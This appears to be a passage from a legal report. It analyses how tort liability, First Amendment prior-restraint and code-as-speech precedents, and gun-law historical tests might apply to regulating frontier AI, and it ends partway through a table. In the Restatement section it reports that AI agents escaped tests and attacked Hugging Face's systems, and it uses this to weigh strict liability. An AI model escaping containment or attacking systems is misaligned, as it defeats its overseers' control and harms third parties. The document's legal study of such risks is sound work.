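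Between 1922 and 1987, it became possible to prevent most crashes by taking care, and the public came to depend on aircraft, but people on the ground remained as helpless as before. The dissenting judges objected that the majority was requiring an innocent householder to prove someone else's fault, and leaving him with the loss if he could not. Callow noted that injured passengers must prove negligence too, but passengers, unlike people on the ground, choose to fly. His better answer was that a court may let a jury infer carelessness from the crash itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

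Crosby had also argued for a stricter rule on test flights, and the FAA had not finished certifying the plane's new fuel system. The majority refused because federal rules already governed the testing of new and modified aircraft. Certification therefore made flying safer and gave judges a reason to relax liability for it. Frontier AI developers cannot yet point to a comparable system, but if a legislature adopts one like the FAA's, they will probably cite it in court as aircraft owners did.

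### Applying the Restatement tests to frontier AI

Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1977, lists six factors. The judge weighs them together, and no single factor has to be decisive. The table applies them to training a frontier model, including the tests a company runs along the way, and to releasing an agent that can act on the internet.

| Factor favouring strict liability | Training a frontier model | Releasing an agent with internet access |
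|---|---|---|
| (a) High risk of some harm to people, land or movable property | Disputed: agents have escaped from tests, but nobody has a reliable probability | Disputed: with millions of users some harm is almost certain, but much of it will be financial |
| (b) The harm is likely to be great | Disputed: experts disagree about how bad a loss of control could be | Disputed: it depends on what the agent can do and which systems it can reach |
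| (c) Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed: it depends on how well a company can isolate a model | Disputed: a company can stop an agent on its own servers, but not a downloaded copy |
| (d) Not a matter of common usage | Mostly favours strict liability: few companies can afford it | Disputed: agents are becoming ordinary tools |
| (e) Unsuitable place | Little help: network connections matter more than the address | Little help: the internet has no remote areas |
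| (f) Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed | Disputed, though everyday agents have obvious uses |

Factor (c) will probably matter most, as it did for aircraft. According to *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), OpenAI was testing its agents with reduced safeguards when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Ordinary negligence law can deal with the incident if better isolation would have contained the agents, but the argument for strict liability is much stronger if no known precaution would have worked. To escape strict liability, developers must argue that reasonable care removes most of the danger, and someone suing them for negligence could then ask why they had not taken that care.

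Factor (a) could be hard to meet when an AI agent harms only data, because the section covers harm to people, land and movable property. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into computer systems, and a court might decide that stolen or altered data doesn't count as movable property. An agent that injured patients by shutting down a hospital's equipment would meet the requirement.

The Restatement (Third), published in 2010, reduces the six factors to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a separate factor, so a developer loses one of its better arguments.

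### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, worked mainly on climate policy before he turned to AI (Filan, 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*). His argument resembles the one for taxing carbon. A company that trains a frontier model risks other people's lives and property, and it will take too many risks unless it pays for the damage. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites someone, however careful the owner was.

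Strict liability would spare victims the difficult job of proving what a careful AI company would have done. But *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, points out that it cannot make a company pay for a disaster larger than its assets, or one that leaves nobody to sue. He would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the larger danger. Suppose a release has probability p of a disaster costing H, and probability q of a lesser accident of the same kind that reaches court. Damages of

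D = pH / q

for the lesser accident would make the company's expected payment equal to the expected cost of the disaster. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 10 chance of a lesser accident, D is $1 billion.

A judge would have to estimate p, and experts disagree enormously about it. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, so an award of $1 billion for a small accident might not survive an appeal. The proposals in Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that would need legislation, such as compulsory liability insurance for companies that train or deploy advanced systems, seem more workable.

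In an online exchange, Weil said that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not common usage under the Restatement (Third) test, because it takes so much computing power, but that the degree of risk would be disputed. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doubts even the claim about common usage, because dangerous abilities will spread as more developers learn to build them. This objection seems wrong for training. Contractors blast rock every day, and courts still don't call blasting common usage, because ordinary people don't do it. The objection is stronger for models in use. Few people fly planes themselves, yet the majority in *Crosby* counted aviation as common, and electricity is also common usage under the Restatement (Third), though one company may supply a whole town.

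His main objection is that a developer doesn't collect everything its model is worth to society, so making it pay for all the harm would lead it to offer too little. If a company had to pay whenever someone used its model's advice on safe doses of a medicine to hurt himself, it would make the model refuse to answer far too often. Weil replies that governments should subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan answers, correctly, that a general subsidy leaves the company with the same reason to avoid each risky answer.

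The objection has less force against a rule limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new germs. Ramakrishnan argues that courts applying such a rule have no clear way to distinguish an ability to attack infrastructure from an ability to find flaws in code. But judges have always had to draw such lines by degree, as they did when separating blasting from other demolition work.

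He also observes that courts apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and generally not to those who sell them. A gun shop, for example, does not do the shooting. This distinction would protect a developer that publishes its model weights for others to run. It fits less well when a company runs the agent on its own servers for a paying customer. That company is closer to the contractors in *Sullivan*, who were liable along with the landowner who had hired them. A company that trains or tests a model for its own purposes is clearly the user.

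Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but let a jury infer fault when a model behaves much as a criminal would, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety. In those cases, negligence would differ little from strict liability in practice. He also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models, and concludes that regulators must be able to act before harm occurs. This problem seems worse under negligence, since a company gains less from not knowing the dangers under strict liability.

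Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung (2024) gave tort law the role of "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because liability deals directly with the risks companies impose on others. Kevin Frazier thinks it is premature to rely on tort law while the norms of AI are so new, and Weil (2025) answers him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's worry is reasonable for negligence, which depends on some standard of careful conduct, but strict liability does not need such a standard.

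### Kierans and colleagues on four other industries

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) asks what AI developers would have to do to show reasonable care. It starts with a 1932 case in which tugboats without working radio receivers lost their cargo in a storm. Most tugs carried none, but the court, in another opinion by Learned Hand, held the owners responsible because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Following industry custom is therefore not a complete defence.

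Kierans and colleagues apply this to the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. A companion document suggests that developers plan how to halt a system whose risks become unacceptable. Many companies had not published such a plan, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies appeared to be in breach of their duty already. That conclusion goes too far. A judge may treat official guidance as evidence of reasonable care, but a victim would still have to show that the missing plan caused the harm. That was simple to show in the tugboat case, since a working radio would have picked up the storm warning.

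Three of the industries studied mainly provide reasons for better record-keeping. Standards for aviation software require developers to document their work from design to final tests, so that outsiders can check it. In hospitals, injured patients often cannot tell whether a doctor or an AI tool made the mistake. In cybersecurity, researchers report flaws to a public register and suppliers fix them, but an AI company may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from a model without retraining it.

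Their fourth example, nuclear power, has its own liability law. In 1957 private insurers would cover each reactor for only $60 million, and companies hesitated to build. The Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy insurance, added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for an accident at the sum of the two. Today the operators provide the additional cover instead of the government. If damages from an accident exceed one plant's insurance, every operator contributes, up to roughly $16 billion altogether. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits what victims can collect but not the damage. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost Japan many times $16 billion.

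They suggest offering AI companies a similar cap in return for certified safety practices, and say that the Act shows how caps can encourage firms to adopt high standards voluntarily. The Act's history gives little support for that claim. American reactor operators needed a federal licence regardless of the cap, and limiting a company's liability gives it less reason to be careful. The shared fund is a more useful model for AI. Each operator may have to pay for a rival's accident and so has an interest in the rival's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Frontier AI also has few companies, and several could afford to contribute to a shared fund.

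### Court rulings on AI

No court appears to have decided whether training or releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, reviewed 559 federal court opinions involving AI and found that judges mostly applied existing doctrines. About 29 per cent of the disputes they classified concerned intellectual property, and only 8 per cent concerned harmful conduct. Their sample leaves out state courts, where many injury cases begin.

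Judges have said more about whether AI is a product. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product even if the product is not abnormally dangerous. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's role-playing chatbots. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her claims for strict product liability and negligence go forward, and in July it refused the company permission for an early appeal, the National Law Review reports. The court treated the app as a product only to the extent that the alleged defects were in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed.

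The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. It did not find that the chatbot was defective or that it caused the death, and its decision does not bind other courts. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* therefore overstates the ruling by calling it a "complete game-changer". Slides from George Mason University (2026) are more accurate, with the wording that the chatbot "may be considered" a product.

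Two later orders in cases against OpenAI did not, as reported, settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve of the cases together, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In April a federal judge let a suit over a killing and suicide continue alongside a similar one in state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026).

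Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE, argues that a chatbot's answers are not products. He relies on a case in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia wrongly called safe. The court refused to hold the publisher liable, because product liability law covers the printed book but not the ideas in it. The comparison works for a model that answers general questions, though a chatbot, unlike a book, can reply to a distressed reader for hours. Tone accepts that the comparison doesn't cover an agent that breaks into someone's computers, and he leaves such cases to ordinary tort law. The same model can give advice and carry out a break-in, so judges will have to decide in each case whether the lawsuit is about what the model said or what it did.

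## The hydrogen-bomb article and the encryption cases

Courts apply liability law after someone is harmed. A government that fears how people will use technical knowledge may prefer to stop it from spreading. In the United States this conflicts with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. A *prior restraint* is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, and American judges presume that these restraints are unconstitutional. The government has still tried to impose them on two subjects that people now compare with frontier AI. In 1979 it sued to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, and for most of the 1990s it required a licence to post encryption software on the internet.

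### Information that is secret from birth

Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified them, no matter who produced them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it doesn't need an official to classify it. On the government's reading, someone who works out a bomb design at home from library books has created a state secret. The Act forbids people to disclose Restricted Data if they have reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign country, and the government can ask a court for an injunction.

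Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken a few undergraduate science courses, spent about six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works. He read published sources and, with the Department of Energy's permission, toured weapons plants and interviewed employees. He and the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, wanted to show that secrecy stifled public debate and protected nobody. In February 1979 the magazine sent his article to the Department and asked it to check the facts. The Department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

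In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article probably did not provide instructions for building a hydrogen bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since it takes heavy industry and a group of gifted scientists. But he thought the article could keep a medium-sized country from pursuing designs that don't work. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left a simple point out of their equation for a chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

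The Supreme Court had left Judge Warren a very narrow exception. In 1931 it had said that in wartime a government might stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 it let two newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and two justices wrote that only direct, immediate and irreparable harm could justify a restraint. Warren ruled that publishing the bomb's design was analogous to publishing troop movements.

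The analogy is weak on immediacy, which matters most. An enemy who learns a sailing date can sink the ship that week, but according to one of the government's own affidavits, countries had taken two to nine years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

Warren also relied on a "disparity of risk". A later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear annihilation. He was in effect multiplying the probability that the article would lead to such a war by the number of deaths, and weighing the result against the damage done by censorship. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing the 4.4 billion people then alive comes to 4,400 expected deaths, so almost any restraint would pass on this reasoning. The requirement of direct and immediate harm seems designed to prevent that, because an official can nearly always describe a remote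 catastrophe. Anyone who asks a court to suppress AI research because it might cause human extinction will face the same difficulty.

### The affidavits and the clearances

The case depended on how much sooner the article would enable another country to have a hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the first atomic bombs, swore for the government that publication would substantially shorten the time needed. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, swore for the magazine that it would help a foreign design group "only by a few days", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Is the H-Bomb Secret Out?* (1979). Scientists from the atomic bomb project had helped to found the federation. The judge decided on written statements and lawyers' arguments, so nobody cross-examined either man.

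The magazine printed excerpts from the affidavits under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*. The excerpts show how few people could judge the article. One government witness said he was not a scientist and lacked the technical competence to assess it, and relied on what other officials had sworn. Five physicists who supported the magazine could not legally read the article. The Justice Department refused to clear three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused clearance on principle because it would have bound them to secrecy. The magazine's lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they had learned.

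The magazine's most useful witnesses therefore came from the government's own laboratories. Ray Kidder, who had worked on thermonuclear weapons at Livermore for many years, swore that the details an outsider could not deduce from public sources would not significantly affect national security. Theodore Postol of the Argonne laboratory said that the article's ideas followed easily from an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors.

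In *The United States vs. The Progressive*, however, one of the magazine's witnesses pointed out that people who work with classified information may find it hard to judge what others could deduce without it. The objection applies to both sides. Bethe may have thought an idea was unknown outside the weapons programme because he had met it only there, while Kidder may have thought it easy to deduce because he already knew the answer. A physicist without clearance could have tested the claim by trying to derive the design from library sources, but could not have checked the result against the real design.

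### The mediation panel

Warren considered appointing a panel of experts as the court's own witnesses, which Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows, but decided that this would only add more conflicting opinions. That conclusion was hasty, since the existing experts disagreed partly because they had hardly spoken to one another.

On 26 March he instead adopted a proposal from FAS for mediation. Each side would name two senior weapons scientists and two representatives of the media. He would choose two scientists and two media people from these names and add a respected lawyer or retired judge as chairman. All five would need security clearance. They would discuss the disputed passages with both sides and report back in ten days. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to decide. The government accepted, the magazine declined, and he issued the injunction, which he believed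 was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

The magazine's refusal is easy to understand. The panel was to deal with "the specific deletions at issue", so the magazine would have started by negotiating over what to cut. Warren had said that he would issue the injunction if the talks failed, which gave the government little reason to compromise. The editors also wanted a ruling that the government could not censor them, and the mediators had no power to issue one.

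FAS also had some prior involvement. George Rathjens, its chairman until shortly before, had urged the magazine not to publish and had alerted the Department of Energy. Its director, Jeremy Stone, had earlier refused Morland's request for help. FAS disclosed both facts to the court, and Rathjens took no part in its decisions on the case. Still, these ties show how hard it was to find anyone who understood the subject, had clearance and had not already taken a position.

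After the injunction, FAS made a second and better proposal. The court would ask the scientists who had sworn affidavits to meet without the lawyers and write a memorandum on where they agreed and disagreed. Experts can settle some points in most disputes by talking, such as whether a particular idea has appeared in print. The participants would already have had clearance, and the court would not have needed the parties' consent. The proposal would have left the free-speech question with the judge, but it would not have helped outsiders check what the cleared scientists told him.

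### How the case ended

The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction after a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen-bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. Warren refused in June, in an opinion the editors were not allowed to read. Physicists at Argonne had meanwhile complained to a senator that the government's affidavits revealed more than the article did, because they confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right. The Department of Energy classified the complaint, and seven newspapers published it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

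On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter in which Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a design of his own. The government dropped its case the next day. The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

The editor, Erwin Knoll, claims in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that the government eventually had to admit that two of the article's three "secret concepts" were already public, and said Morland had got the third wrong. Knoll was a party to the case, but Hansen's letter supports him on how much an amateur could find out. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. The need for advanced industry, which the judge acknowledged, was probably a bigger obstacle than ignorance of the design.

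The government withdrew before an appeals court decided whether it can suppress "born secret" information that a private person has worked out independently. The Act is still in force, and officials who want to classify AI research can cite it as a precedent. They can also cite the case, but it produced only a trial judge's temporary order, which lasted six months and did not keep the information secret.

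### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government long treated it as a military technology and kept it on the Munitions List, alongside missiles and tanks. Exporting an encryption program required a licence, and officials counted posting one on the internet as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while a student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. The government at first claimed that even the paper needed one, but it had dropped this claim by the time of the appeal, according to the transcript published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In late 1996 civilian encryption moved to the Commerce Department's export list. The new rules exempted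 printed books, so code could be exported freely on paper but not on disk.

Programmers write *source code*, text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. The rules covered both, but Bernstein's case concerned only source code.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, ruled two to one for Daniel Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher held that the encryption export rules were a prior restraint on scientific expression, because they gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. She wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. A licensing system for speech must set a short deadline for the decision and allow a quick appeal, where the censor must prove that suppression is needed,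 according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a way of controlling a machine. Judge Bright, who joined Fletcher, also found some merit in the dissent, according to Internet Library.

The court withdrew the ruling on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department exempted publicly available source code from licensing, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein revised his complaint in 2002 to challenge the new rules, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and in 2003 a judge dismissed the case because the government was not threatening to enforce the rules against him.

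People often cite *Bernstein* for the principle that "code is speech", but some summaries misdescribe the case. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of possible controls on AI, Mark and Scher (2025) wrongly describe Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws. They correctly say that the decision is not binding, but wrongly attribute this to the government withdrawing the case. The court had withdrawn its own opinion. They also write that the Ninth Circuit refused to treat object code as speech, but Fletcher limited her holding to source code as cryptographers use it, and a footnote left object code undecided.

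### Weapon, machine, recipe or speech

Two other appeals courts issued rulings that still stand. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The trial judge ruled against him because he regarded source code as mainly a device for doing a job. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, comparing source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Mark and Scher quote the court's qualification that judges should also consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed, so it never decided whether the old ones were constitutional.

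*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the encryption on film DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on his website, and the film studios sued him under a 1998 law that bans tools for getting around copy protection. The Second Circuit agreed with Corley that a program can be speech. It said that a recipe is still speech even though it calls for an oven, and that a novel written in ones and zeros would deserve the same protection as one in English. But the court also compared the program to a skeleton key, and it ruled against Corley because Congress had banned the program for its ability to unlock DVDs rather than for any idea it expressed.

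| Analogy | Who used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | The State Department | Exporters of encryption needed a licence, as they did for arms |
| Machine | The dissenter in *Bernstein* and the trial judge in *Junger* | The First Amendment offered little or no protection |
| Equation | The majority in *Bernstein* | The licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint |
| Musical score | The appeals court in *Junger* | Source code was speech, but its function also counted |
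| Recipe and skeleton key | The appeals court in *Corley* | The program was speech, and Congress could still ban it |

*Corley* is the most useful of the three for AI because the court did not choose between its two analogies. Code is both a text and a tool, so the judges asked which one the law targeted. If a law targets the ideas in the code, courts apply *strict scrutiny*. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Courts apply *intermediate scrutiny* to a law that targets what the code does. Under this test, which the government often passes, the interest needs only to be substantial and unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden speech much more than necessary.

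### Mark and Scher on licensing and classified research

Mark and Scher consider two policies, licensing the release of frontier models and classifying dangerous AI research. They assess the parts of AI software separately because they think the First Amendment protects some more than others. People write training algorithms in Python, teach them to students and discuss them with colleagues, so those algorithms are probably protected, as Snuffle's source code was. Mark and Scher conclude that model weights are probably unprotected, because weights are instructions to a machine and nobody writes them or discusses them one number at a time.

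They compare a model to a skyscraper. The architect may be expressing something through the building, but its lift shafts and fire exits express nothing. They concede that an opponent could say the expressive parts of a language model are harder to separate from the rest, because its function is to produce language.

*Bernstein* does not adequately support this conclusion about weights. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is protected, and the Second Circuit was willing to protect it in some circumstances. The conclusion therefore rests on the argument that nobody uses weights to communicate, which is reasonable but has not been tested in court.

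Mark and Scher think that licensing would probably survive even if the First Amendment applies, provided it had procedural safeguards. *Bernstein* suggests that these would be clear criteria, a short deadline and a prompt appeal in which the government has to justify a refusal. An agency that could leave an application unanswered for a year would repeat the fault that Fletcher found in the encryption rules. The deadline could be hard to meet, because testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes time. Mark and Scher also think that Congress would have to pass a new law, since the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies claim powers of great economic and political importance under vague old statutes.

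Classifying research would be much harder to defend. An order forbidding scientists to publish their findings is a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to prove that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher propose the Atomic Energy Act as a model. A statute would help, because Warren gave great weight to the one before him. But when Congress first passed that Act in 1946, most of the people who knew how to build a bomb had worked on a secret government project. AI researchers have published their methods openly for decades, many of them work abroad, and a paper on a more efficient way to train models has countless harmless uses. The government would find it very hard to persuade a judge that publishing such a paper would lead directly to a catastrophe.

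### The dispute over weights and outputs

The legal scholars Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that courts should uphold laws like California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They argue that weights almost never express anything, because no human writes them or can read them. They also say that a model's outputs are not human speech, since ChatGPT can describe a beetle's mating habits that its engineers know nothing about, or name a favourite Beatle when its engineers and the user all prefer another. In their view, a model is at most a tool for expression, and a safety rule about tools need only pass intermediate scrutiny. They compare SB 1047 to a ban on lighting fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They accept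 that a court should strike down a law against AI systems that criticise the government.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite result. Paradis, a lawyer in private practice who also lectures at Columbia, argues that weights are a record of the speech on which a company trained the model, and that choosing the training texts is an editorial judgment like a newspaper's. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News will describe the world differently from one trained on MSNBC. He considers it irrelevant that people can't read weights, because they can't read the pits on a compact disc either. He would give algorithms less protection than weights, because algorithms mostly tell a machine how to do something.

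| | Algorithms | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and Scher | Probably protected | Probably not protected | Protected when a person uses the model to speak |
| Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein | Sometimes expression, but open to regulation of their function | Almost never expression | Generally not protected speech |
| Paradis | Mostly intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Left open |

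The compact disc is a poor comparison because a disc plays back the same song that the musicians recorded, whereas weights can produce an endless variety of texts, including contradictory ones. Paradis admits this difference but doubts that it matters under existing law. His point about training data is stronger. He notes that the Chinese authorities review models' training data and answers to ensure they express approved ideas, and an American law with that purpose should face strict scrutiny. A law that restricts weights because the model can help make a biological weapon has a different purpose, and under *Corley* it would probably face only intermediate scrutiny even if weights are speech.

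Lawfare seems less convincing on outputs. A person who asks a model to draft a political leaflet and then hands it out is clearly engaging in speech, as Mark and Scher say. Readers also have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign senders may have had no First Amendment rights. By that reasoning, the First Amendment could protect a chatbot's answers for the reader's sake, even if nobody meant to say them.

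Judges have only begun to deal with these questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a boy's suicide, the court said in May 2025 that it was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but it let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights. Also in 2025, a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-made election material after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. A person had chosen to make and publish that video, so the ruling offers little guidance on output that no person intended. No court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech.

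### Why the encryption controls failed, and whether weights differ

US export controls on encryption left ordinary users abroad with worse protection for years, but anyone determined to get strong encryption could do so. Opponents of AI regulation often argue that these controls failed and that controls on AI software would fail too. To get export approval in the 1990s, American companies sold foreigners weaker versions of their software, often with keys only 40 bits long. Such a key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and in 1995 a French student broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a couple of larger computers. The 128-bit keys sold to Americans had 2⁸⁸ times as many values, far too many for anyone to search. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP nevertheless spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and his supporters later exported a new version as a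 printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned.

Encryption was hard to contain for several reasons. A strong encryption program is short, runs on an ordinary computer, and is free to copy. A competent mathematician can write a new one from a published description, and many of the best cryptographers lived outside the United States. The rules covered only exports, so people could lawfully share the software within the country until somebody sent it abroad. Banks and software companies needed strong encryption for online commerce, so the controls had rich and persistent opponents.

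Like encryption software, model weights are easy to copy, so a government cannot contain them once a company has published them. They also have powerful commercial defenders. But recreating a frontier model's weights from a description of its training takes a data centre and a great deal of money. Running the largest models also requires expensive hardware, though, as RAND cautions, AI would come to resemble encryption if dangerous models ran on ordinary computers. A government can therefore act while only one company holds the weights, an opportunity it never had with encryption.

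The opportunity to control a model's weights may be short, because a thief can copy them and a rival can train its own model with similar abilities, as DeepSeek did. An American rule would not bind a foreign developer. Controls on weights are therefore more likely to delay the spread of a dangerous ability than to prevent it. A delay is still valuable if engineers use it to repair the flaws that a model could exploit, but legislators would have to specify that purpose in the law.

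The federal government has already tried to control model weights through export law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted weights that a developer had published, which was realistic but meant that a company could avoid the requirement by publishing its model's weights. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the rule provides no evidence about whether such controls work.

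Training algorithms resemble encryption much more closely than weights do. They are short texts that researchers can read, remember and rewrite, and people in many countries understand them. On Mark and Scher's analysis, they also have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection, because text that people can learn from one another is easy to recognise as speech as well as easy to spread. Classifying AI research would therefore be less practical than controlling weights, and courts would be more likely to strike it down.

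## The gun cases and the proposal to appoint a historian

Since 2022, the US Supreme Court has required judges to apply a *history-and-tradition test* to gun laws, which asks whether a law resembles much older ones. Judges may not weigh a gun law's burden against the government's reasons for it, as they do with laws that burden speech. The test does not govern AI laws, but it requires judges to reason by historical analogy. Within months, two federal judges who had to apply it were asking whether they needed a historian.

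### How the test works

The Second Amendment protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) the Supreme Court held that individuals have this right whether or not they serve in a militia, and that it covers keeping a handgun at home for self-defence. For the next 14 years lower courts mostly asked whether a gun law did enough for public safety to justify its burden, and they upheld nearly all the challenged laws.

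*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) ended that practice. New York licensed people to carry handguns in public only if they could show a special need. The Court struck down the law 6–3 and told judges to follow two steps.

A judge first asks whether the law restricts what the Second Amendment's text covers, which is "the people" keeping or bearing "arms". If it does, the judge presumes that the law is unconstitutional, and the government must show that it fits the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation. Governments usually try to show this by citing old laws as analogues. Under the Supreme Court's *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026), the judge checks how many places adopted the old laws, how far people accepted them as lawful, and whether they are "relevantly similar" to the modern one. To assess similarity, the judge compares *how* and *why* each law restricts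 guns.

This differs from the relevant similarity a policymaker needs, because the judge doesn't ask whether the old law worked. A law that most states adopted without complaint helps the government a great deal even if it was useless, while a law that only one town adopted barely helps even if it was effective. The test therefore establishes what earlier Americans thought a government was allowed to do, but it provides very little evidence about whether a policy is wise.

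*Bruen* does not require a "historical twin". The Court said that "unprecedented societal concerns or dramatic technological changes" might call for a more nuanced approach, but it did not say how much looser the comparison could then be.

The Supreme Court partly answered the question in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). A Texas court had found that Zackey Rahimi was a credible threat to his partner and had barred him from having guns. Police later found a gun and a copy of the order in his home. An appeals court threw out his conviction because it found no founding-era tradition of disarming people like him. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one, holding that the law he was convicted under "fits comfortably" within the tradition, according to *Supreme Court Report Volume 31 Issue 17*, a bulletin from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general.

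The Court relied on two kinds of old law. Surety laws required people who seemed likely to turn violent to post a bond, and "going armed" laws punished people who terrified others with weapons, sometimes by taking the weapons away. Neither dealt specifically with domestic violence, but together they supported the principle that a government may disarm someone who threatens others. Since *Rahimi*, judges compare a modern law with the principles behind the old ones and do not need a close match. Justice Thomas, who had written *Bruen*, applied the same test and dissented.

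### Hawaii's law on guns in shops

Traditionally, anyone may enter a shop, armed or not, unless the owner objects. After *Bruen*, Hawaii reversed this rule for guns. People with a carry permit could bring a handgun into a shop or restaurant only if the owner had expressly agreed, for example by putting up a sign. Three permit holders from Maui County and a gun-rights organisation sued.

The first step was easy because the permit holders were among "the people" and wanted to "bear" handguns. Hawaii argued that the right had never included taking a gun onto someone else's property without consent. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, replied that this was a historical argument and so belonged to the second step, where the state had the burden of proof. Hawaii offered four kinds of evidence.

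| Hawaii's evidence | How it restricted guns | Why | The majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial laws from 1721 to 1771, in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and New York | Mostly banned hunting on other people's land without permission | To stop poaching | They covered land with game, not shops, and hardly affected self-defence |
| Louisiana law of 1865 | Banned carrying guns on another person's premises without consent | To disarm Black people after emancipation | A racist law that was neither widespread nor widely accepted |
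| Oregon law of 1893 | Banned armed trespass on enclosed premises | To protect landowners, presumably | One state, far too late, and perhaps not about shops |
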